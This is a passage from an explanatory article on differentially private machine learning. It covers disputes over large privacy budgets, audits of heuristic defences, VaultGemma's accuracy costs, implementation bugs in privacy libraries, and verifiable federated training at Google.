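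The critics' version of DP-SGD was also poor, reaching 44 percent accuracy at ε = 8. Modi and colleagues cite work from the same year that passed 80 percent at about the same ε. The critics used attacks from 2017 and 2018. They also measured success over groups of records, so they could have missed a few badly exposed people.

### The dispute over relaxed definitions

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also object that developers use relaxed versions of differential privacy. They cite *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019), which reported that such versions leak more. Jayaraman and Evans trained models to the same ε with different methods of adding up the privacy loss, then attacked them. At ε = 10, the attack reliably identified 329 training-set members when they had used Rényi differential privacy, a more refined method, and none when they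 had simply added up the loss of each step.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, replied that the comparison was misleading. With a refined method, a developer can prove a lower ε for the same training run, and so can add less noise when aiming for a fixed ε. Models trained under the refined method leaked more because they were trained with less noise, but they were also much more accurate.

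To show this, they rearranged the original results so that each row contained models with about the same training error, and therefore about the same noise. In one row, the simple method gave ε = 100 and the attack found 152 members, while the refined method gave ε = 1 and the attack found 122. In their own experiments, the same level of noise gave an ε of 8,421 by simple addition, 37,722 by an older "advanced" theorem and 10 by the Rényi method. At that noise level, the attack caught 7.8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 5 percent, regardless of how ε was calculated.

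Mironov invented Rényi differential privacy, so he was defending his own work, but his reply is convincing. "Relaxed" is a misleading word for a method that assumes the same attacker and calculates the limit more precisely. The original experiment still matters in practice, because if the hospital switches to a better privacy accountant and uses the improvement to reduce the noise, its patients are less protected even though its ε stays the same.

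Erlingsson and colleagues also corrected a formula that the critics later relied on. The older formula limits the attacker's advantage to e^ε − 1, which is 1.72 at ε = 1 and therefore uninformative, because the advantage can never exceed 1. They proved a limit of about 1 − e^(−ε), or 0.63 at ε = 1. The two inequalities for true and false positive rates given earlier lower it further, to 0.46. At ε = 8, even the lowest of these limits is 0.999, so the critics are right about large values of ε if ε is all that a developer reports.

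### Five unproven defences, tested again

A heuristic defence is a protection with no proof, supported only by the attacks it has withstood. Designers of such defences often claim that they protect data as well as DP-SGD does, with better accuracy. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested five of them on CIFAR-10:

- **HAMP** trains the model to be less confident. It then replaces the model's confidence values with random ones that leave the possible answers in the same order.
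- **RelaxLoss** pushes the model's error back up whenever it falls below a set level, so that the model does not fit its training data too closely.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. The final model learns from their answers, and for each record it uses only models that never trained on that record.
- **Data-free distillation** trains a first model on the real data, uses it to generate synthetic images, and trains the published model only on those.
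- **Self-supervised learning** learns to recognise visual features from images without labels, then adds a simple classifier. Nobody designed it as a privacy defence, but the researchers included it because standard attacks can miss what it leaks.

They found three faults in earlier tests of such defences. The first was that the tests averaged results across everyone in the data, so a "defence" that revealed only whether one particular person was in the data would pass if the dataset were large enough. The researchers used 20,000 models trained without any defence to measure the exposure of each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the likelihood-ratio attack caught 4 percent of members overall, but it caught the most exposed image 99.9 percent of the time.

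Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so the evaluation used 500 planted canaries and 64 models for each defence. The canaries had to be about as exposed as the single most exposed real image. The 500 most exposed real images were unsuitable because exposure falls quickly down the ranking, and the attack caught only 63 percent of them. Images with random wrong labels came much closer to the exposure of the top image.

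The second fault was weak attacks. HAMP scrambles the confidence values that the standard attack relies on. Aerni and colleagues ignored those values and checked whether the model still gave the right answer for 18 slightly shifted or mirrored copies of an image. A model is more likely to do so if the image was in its training data. This nearly tripled the number of training images the attack identified. For self-supervised learning, they attacked the part of the model that extracts features by checking how similar its outputs were for two altered copies of the same image.

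SELENA's designers had proved that its 25 models reveal nothing about a record if the attacker queries only that record. But a record can also leak through queries about a similar one. Suppose the hospital has mislabelled one of Anna's scans and also holds a nearly identical scan taken a minute later. When the final model is trained on the second scan, it may learn the wrong label from models that trained on the first. The designers thought such pairs were unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found near-duplicates with different labels in CIFAR-10. To test SELENA, Aerni and colleagues used mislabelled images with duplicates as canaries.

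The third fault was an unfair comparison with DP-SGD. None of the five earlier evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80 percent accuracy. They used old versions of the method with a moderate ε, even though the defences being promoted had no ε. Aerni and colleagues did not require a meaningful guarantee from DP-SGD either. They used modern training techniques and tuned one model to at least 88 percent accuracy, which gave an ε above 3,000, and another to 91 percent, which gave an ε above 100 million.

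The table gives the share of members correctly identified at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The usual test measures this on ordinary images, and the new test measures it on canaries, using an attack suited to the defence.

| Method | Accuracy | Usual test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
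| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo version) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

For most of the defences, the new test found at least ten times as much leakage as the usual one. Data-free distillation looked the safest of the five under the usual test but was the second worst under the new one. Some earlier papers had argued that this kind of method was private because the synthetic images did not look like the real ones. HAMP did best of the five, but it still leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD at the same accuracy.

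SELENA is a partial exception. When the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8 percent, the attack detected 63.2 percent of its canaries, so SELENA was more accurate and leaked less. Neither defence would be acceptable for medical records, though. In a harsher version of the test, where the training data always included a copy of every canary, the attack detected 99.7 percent of SELENA's canaries.

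The comparison wasn't perfectly even. The researchers designed special canaries for SELENA and self-supervised learning, but they tested DP-SGD with three standard kinds of canary and the standard attack, because they knew of no better attack on the final model. A better one could raise the figures of 2.7 and 9.5 percent. All the results also come from one set of photographs. Still, researchers have attacked DP-SGD far more than any of the five other defences, so it would be surprising if better attacks closed the whole gap.

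Aerni and colleagues' undefended model already used weight decay, which works much like L2 regularisation, and trained on shifted and mirrored images, another common measure against overfitting. The attack still caught every canary. RelaxLoss also limits overfitting, and it did worst of the five defences. Aerni and colleagues did not test dropout, so their results do not directly answer Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, but measures against overfitting seem unlikely to protect the hospital's most unusual patients.

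The critics' objection about training time has also weakened. Their software processed records one at a time, which made training 15 to 40 times slower. Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD took about as much computation as the most efficient defences they studied.

Damien Desfontaines, in *Paper highlight*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, blames the earlier results on incentives. Researchers who invent a defence can only make their paper harder to publish by improving the attack on it, whereas improving a differential privacy proof can only improve the number they report. Desfontaines sells advice on privacy technology and has long favoured differential privacy, but the argument fits what happened to these five defences. Vendors of privacy products have the same incentive not to improve attacks on their own defences.

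If the hospital can't use a small ε, it should probably still prefer DP-SGD to these alternatives. It would then have to describe the protection as unproven, because an ε of 3,000 guarantees almost nothing.

### Why a loose guarantee can still stop attacks

The attacker in the proof has every record except one. Most real attackers know far less, and the records they don't know help to hide the one they want.

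Suppose the hospital publishes the total of some blood value over all its patients, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Anna's value adds 4 to the total. An attacker who knows everyone else's values can subtract them, which leaves either noise alone or noise plus 4. If Anna is equally likely to be included or left out, this attacker can tell which is true 97.7 percent of the time. Another attacker doesn't know the other patients' values and can only estimate their total, with a standard deviation of about 10. That uncertainty acts as additional noise and lowers the chance of being right to 58 percent.

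*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition called practical membership privacy. The definition assumes an attacker who has a list of candidates and knows that a random half are in the data, but not which half. It uses the same kind of inequality as differential privacy, averaged over all the datasets that could have been drawn from the list. Its ε is never larger than the differential privacy ε for the same procedure, and is often much smaller.

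In the best cases, the practical ε was 75 times smaller than the ordinary ε. A procedure with an ordinary ε of 7.5 then has a practical ε of 0.1. The limit on the success rate is 99.9 percent for the all-knowing attacker and 52.5 percent for the attacker with the list. Other cases were less reassuring, such as a simulation with an ordinary ε of about 28.5 and a practical ε of 2.14, which still lets the attacker be right up to 89 percent of the time.

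The protection was better when the records resembled one another. The gap between the two attackers was largest when the data contained extreme outliers, because only the all-knowing attacker could use them.

The researchers analysed two basic procedures, not DP-SGD, and some of their simulations had only six records in the dataset. If the hospital later publishes statistics about the same patients, an attacker may also be able to work out who else was in the data, so practical guarantees cannot be added together across releases as ordinary ones can. Lowy and colleagues therefore don't recommend replacing differential privacy with their definition.

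Uncertainty about the other records can't fully explain the results of Aerni and colleagues either, because their attacker knew 49,500 of the 50,000 training images and still caught few of the canaries in the DP-SGD models. The attack was probably limited by seeing only the finished model, and by the fact that nobody had chosen the dataset and starting weights to maximise leakage. Clipping probably also reduces leakage, even with almost no noise. Aerni and colleagues regard a proper theory of leakage from natural data as an open problem.

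Until such a theory exists, a large ε may or may not protect a given model. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that uses the model's weights against models trained with various values of ε, and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

### The price of a strong proof

If the hospital wants a guarantee that is meaningful without attack tests, it needs a small ε. Without public pretraining, the best private results for CIFAR-10 that Modi and colleagues cite, from 2021 and 2022, are about 60 percent accuracy at ε = 1 and a little over 80 percent at ε = 8, compared with more than 99 percent without privacy. Pretraining on public photographs recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the people in those photographs.

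Google avoided that problem with VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model that it trained privately from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε = 2 with δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. They reached it partly by using large batches of about 518,000 passages of text, which kept the noise in each training step small compared with what the model learned from the whole batch.

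The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. A long document fills several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. If a short text appears in seven sequences, the proven limit for that text loosens to ε = 14, with δ of about 0.00002.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some passages.

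VaultGemma's protection made it much less capable. The table compares it with two unprotected models: Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

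Google says private training now produces models about as useful as unprotected ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest for general knowledge, which depends most on remembering individual facts.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness more closely in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked what share of the claims matched Wikipedia's articles. On artificial intelligence, 43 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52 percent for Gemma 3 1B and 28 percent for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, at about 39 percent each. The science articles were all newer than GPT-2, so it could not have trained on them, though VaultGemma probably had.

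They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles about recent AI products, which is closer to what the hospital would do with its letters. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 percent of the model's claims about these products were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 percent. Private training gave 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8, so it had taught the model little or nothing about the new products. It did not make the model forget what it already knew. These scores came from an automatic checker that often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but the judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

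Another experiment measured how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. The researchers invented countries and capitals and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Noise does more harm when the dataset is small, as it was here, so a model trained on a larger dataset should do better.

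To some extent this is what the hospital wants, since the model should not learn a diagnosis that appears in only one patient's letters. Unfortunately, the private models made up answers where they had failed to learn something. DP-SGD also does not distinguish private facts from useful ones, so a dangerous side effect mentioned in three letters is about as hard for the model to learn as a secret mentioned in the same number.

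## Where the proof and the running system differ

A proof of differential privacy describes a mathematical procedure, but developers train the model with software. If the software adds too little noise or draws batches differently than the proof assumes, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the model. Researchers keep finding such mismatches, even in Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training.

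### Noise that was 4,096 times too small

In February 2022, a research team published backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips signals inside the network instead of each record's finished gradient. They reported 98.9 percent accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21, a privacy guarantee about thirty times stronger than that of the best earlier methods. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the published code in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) and showed that it did not meet the claimed guarantee.

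Their canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it, and their attack flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. With 174 false alarms, the claimed ε of 0.21 would allow only about 216 correct detections. The results showed that the true ε was above 2.79, with less than a one in ten billion chance of error. They estimated that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 percent confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

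The attack showed that the guarantee was false but not why, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code. Training software usually averages the error over a batch, which divides each record's signal by the batch size, here 4,096. The program clipped the signals after this division, so one record could still change the result by the full clipping limit. But the program scaled the noise for a limit 4,096 times smaller.

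A simple check would have caught the mistake. The length of a batch's gradient should never exceed the number of records times the most that one record may contribute, but in this code it did. The team accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy programs with very similar mistakes.

### Bugs in privacy libraries

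Attacking finished models is a slow way to find bugs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* presents a tool that developers can run in their ordinary software tests. It runs a program on one dataset and records every noisy result. Then it runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and substitutes the recorded results for the new ones. Everything outside the noise functions should be identical in both runs. If it isn't, private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise function in the two runs. If they differ by more than the limit declared in the program, the noise is too small.

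The researchers tested 12 libraries and report 13 violations, including these:

| Software | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise, covariance | limits extreme values, then calculates with the original data | one outlier can have unlimited influence |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | squares only the lower end of a value's range | for values from 0 to 10, it assumes an influence of 0 instead of 100 |
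| Synthcity, PrivBayes | multiplies the noise by a number that can be zero | sometimes adds no noise |
| MOSTLY AI | runs two noisy steps but counts one | spends 2ε and reports ε |
| Private-PGM, JAM | assumes one record can change a score by 2 | the true maximum is 4 |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | takes the list of possible answers from the data | reveals whether anyone had a rare diagnosis |

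The original research code for JAM had the right value. Someone seems to have introduced the error when moving the method to a new package, so a correct program can become incorrect without any change to the theory.

Clipping also fails on some values. Software uses a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether this value is above a limit always gives false, so a rule that cuts values above the limit leaves it unchanged. The researchers fed such values and infinities to six libraries, and only Google's handled them correctly throughout.

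An attack on the output would probably have missed several of these bugs. For example, few audits are tight enough to reveal that MOSTLY AI's software used the same privacy budget twice. Another bug, a missing logarithm in SmartNoise's SQL tool, made the reported privacy loss too high. No attack could find that bug, because the tool leaked no more than it reported.

The tool can also miss bugs, because it checks only the datasets and program paths that the tester tries. The researchers stopped at the first bug they found in each method. They found no violations in several libraries, including OpenDP and JAX-Privacy.

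### A division that the proof leaves out

Sometimes the code follows the published algorithm, but the proof covers a slightly different one. The usual proof of DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of gradients but not the division by the expected batch size. Wang and colleagues point out that this division is harmless only if the divisor doesn't depend on the data. The expected batch size is the number of records times the sampling probability, so if software calculates it from the data, adding one person's record makes the divisor larger.

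Suppose a dataset has four records without Anna's and five with it, and every step uses all of them. Dividing the noise by 5 instead of 4 makes its spread 20 percent smaller. An attacker couldn't detect this from one weight, but the noise shrinks in every weight, and with 26,000 weights the attacker can measure its spread to within about half a percent. The larger divisor also shrinks the total of the other patients' gradients. If those gradients all point away from Anna's, this shrinkage adds to the change her own gradient causes and can almost double it.

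Wang and colleagues' formulas give a worst-case μ of about 2.1 instead of 1 for the hospital's 100 full-batch steps with 20,000 patients and a million weights. With 100 million weights, μ would be above 7, because the attacker could measure the spread of the noise more precisely.

Wang and colleagues audited four published methods: DPSGD-HF, DPSUR, DP-FETA and PrivImage. DPSUR has its own training code, which divides by the actual size of each batch. The other three use versions of Opacus that don't divide as the methods' papers describe, so the researchers reran them with version 0.15.0, which does. They compared one step of training on four images with one step on five, and repeated this 10,000 times. All four methods leaked more than their claimed guarantees allowed.

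The researchers used tiny datasets because the effect is strongest on them and the attack takes too much computation on larger ones. Results on tiny datasets are enough to refute the claim, since the definition covers datasets of every size, but they don't show how much a normal training run leaks. For 60,000 images, the researchers had to calculate the guarantee. It was noticeably weaker than claimed for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size, and close to the claim for DPSUR. This doesn't prove that the three methods leak more than claimed. The analysis is exact when every step uses all the records, but for random batches it assumes an attacker who also knows which records were in each batch.

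The problem depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. If neighbours differ by replacing one record with another, both have the same number of records, so the divisor doesn't change. The hospital could adopt that definition and treat the number of patients as public, but its run would have a μ of 2 anyway.

Since version 1.0, Opacus has by default rounded the expected batch size down to a whole number before dividing by it. With a sampling probability of 0.005, an extra record changes the divisor at only one dataset size in 200. For example, going from 140,199 to 140,200 records raises the divisor from 700 to 701 and shrinks the noise by 0.14 percent. An attacker can estimate the spread of the noise from 1.5 million weights to within about 0.06 percent, and so has a fair chance of noticing the change in a single training step.

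Tudor Cebere, the first author of *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, reported the problem to the Opacus project in 2023. In his test on a small dataset, Opacus reported an ε of about 1.2, while the audit measured about 2.5. He saw no such gap for large datasets, but Wang and colleagues dispute this for the unlucky sizes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* described the problem as still unpatched in February 2026, and Wang and colleagues found the same division in version 1.5.4. Neither paper records a response from the maintainers. Developers can avoid the problem by using an Opacus setting that skips the division and then dividing by a fixed number themselves.

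Earlier audits of DP-SGD missed this mismatch for years because they tested the noisy sum, which is also what the proof analyzes. For a large dataset, the mismatch is probably a small risk compared with a bug like the one in backpropagation clipping, but it takes almost no effort to fix.

### Shuffled batches

The proof of DP-SGD also assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the records and cut the list into equal batches, which is faster and easier to implement. In 2024 work that Wang and colleagues cite, Chua and colleagues reported that some developers who shuffle still publish the guarantee for independently sampled batches.

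Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are 100 batches and so little noise that anyone can see whether a batch contains Anna's record. If her record has an independent 1 percent chance of entering each batch, there is a 37 percent chance that training never uses it, so an attacker who never mistakes a non-member for a member can identify at most 63 percent of members. With shuffling, every member's record is in exactly one batch, so the attacker can identify them all.

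More noise narrows this gap, but the published ε still applies to a different procedure. A developer who shuffles can get a valid limit by assuming that the attacker knows which batch contains Anna's record. For ten passes over the data with a noise multiplier of 1, this assumption gives a μ of 3.2, while the analysis for random batches of 1 percent gives roughly 0.4. The true value for shuffling could be far below 3.2, but the developer can't claim 0.4 without a proof. The mismatch is visible in the data-loading code, but an attack on the finished model is unlikely to reveal it.

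### Rounding errors

Proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Suppose a hospital adds noise to a count before publishing it, using a computer that keeps three significant digits, and the true count is either 0 or 1. If the count is 0, the published number is just the noise, which could be 0.00123. If the count is 1, the noise would have to be −0.99877 to give the same result, but the nearest numbers this computer can store are −0.998 and −0.999. Anyone who sees 0.00123 therefore knows that the count was 0, however small ε is.

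Real computers keep about 7 or 16 digits, so the gaps are much smaller, but an attacker can read every digit. Ilya Mironov described this attack in 2012 and found that all four general-purpose privacy systems then publicly available were vulnerable. Ten years later, Jin and colleagues extended it to Gaussian noise and reported success rates of up to 93 percent against DP-SGD.

Programs can avoid the gaps by using only whole numbers for both the data and the noise. However, Jin and colleagues found that common programs take longer to draw a large whole-number noise value than a small one, so someone who can time the program can estimate the noise and subtract it. A proof about the published numbers doesn't rule out this attack because it doesn't cover running time.

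Rounding can also invalidate robustness certificates. On the three-digit computer, adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100 in that order gives 0 instead of 0.8, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If a score above 0.5 means "relapse", a proof about exact numbers would certify "relapse" for a scan that the program rates as clear. Jin and colleagues searched for small input changes that exploit such errors. They succeeded for more than half of the certified inputs they tried on random linear classifiers, and less often on neural networks. Jia and Rinard found similar counterexamples to the results of a complete verifier. A verifier can prevent this by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, as long as it models the same order of operations as the program that reads the scans.

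### Code with machine-checked proofs

SampCert, a project by Amazon Web Services and several universities, addresses errors in the noise. Its programs draw Laplace and Gaussian noise in whole numbers and come with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Amazon uses these programs in its privacy services.

The proofs assume a source of fair random bits and don't cover how long a program takes to run. They also don't protect against a developer requesting the wrong amount of noise. Backpropagation clipping would have leaked just as much with a perfect noise generator, because the error was in the noise level passed to the generator.

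Other researchers have built programming languages that can prove a whole program is private. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* says that hardly anyone uses them because developers would have to learn an unfamiliar language and rewrite their existing systems. As a compromise, it recommends using libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics wherever possible. These libraries supply vetted building blocks and track how much one record can change the result.

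The hospital could also give outsiders a zero-knowledge version of the cryptographic proof of correct training mentioned earlier, which would keep the data secret. The proof would stop the hospital from secretly leaving out the noise, but the faulty code for backpropagation clipping would have passed this check too.

### A checklist for claimed guarantees

A clinic that wants to use the hospital's model can't repeat all these checks, but it can ask about them. NIST published Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, in March 2025 for readers in this position. It arranges the questions as a pyramid, with the privacy budget and the unit of privacy at the top, the algorithms and the correctness of the software in the middle, and security and data collection at the base. A failure at one level undermines everything above it, so a small ε means little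 if the noise is wrong or if staff can copy the raw records.

Joseph Near and David Darais, two of the guide's four authors, had also worked on backpropagation clipping. The guide warns about rounding, timing and other implementation errors, and advises developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own. The clinic should at least ask which records count as neighbours, how the software draws its batches, what it divides by, and which version of the library the hospital used. The clinic still needs evidence for each answer, because the guide doesn't certify anything.

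### Training that outsiders can check

Correct code doesn't assure a patient of privacy if the patient can't check that the hospital ran it. Google has the same problem with Gboard, its Android keyboard, which learns to predict words from what people type. In the older system, phones computed gradients and sent them to Google's servers, and nobody outside Google could check what the servers did with them. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) listed verifying server-side privacy guarantees as a key challenge.

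Google described a solution in autumn 2026. It relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep their contents secret even from the computer's owner and can prove which program they are running. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, explain how it works:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with a policy that names it as the only program allowed to read the data.
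2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training examples and ties them to that policy.
3. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to hardware running the approved program.
4. The program trains the model and releases only results with noise added.

Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes an earlier use of the same idea to find common new words. The newer system can run any Python program, including a full training run.

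The design also limits how far back the program can restart after a crash. Suppose the program publishes a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206. It can restart from the state it saved after round 200 or later, but not from an earlier one. Otherwise Google could make it repeat a published round with fresh noise and average the two results to remove some of the noise.

The new system also improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Because the phones upload their data before training starts, the program can plan when to use each upload. For one English model, no phone contributed more than 3 times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to 8 times in the old system. This reduced the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16.

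The best new model had a ρ of 0.215 (a μ of about 0.66), compared with 0.641 (about 1.13) for the model in use. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, people typed just as fast with the new model. Training it took three weeks instead of two months. So far, Google has trained only models with up to 10 million parameters this way, far fewer than a chat assistant has.

Users still have to trust parts of the system. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security limitations, and that an observer may learn something from side channels such as timing. The key service tries to delete old keys but doesn't guarantee it. Google can also load private code that processes each user's data separately, and auditors have to judge from the public program whether this is safe. Google's staff can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the published guarantee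 doesn't include any benefit from random batches.

The hardware guarantees only that the published program is the one that runs, so someone competent has to read that program. A short program in the paper's appendix, meant only to illustrate the interface, adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a running total. The result is 11 about one time in 21 if the total is 1, but never if the total is 0. Protected hardware would run the program as written, and an auditor would have to notice that it isn't differentially private at any acceptable δ.
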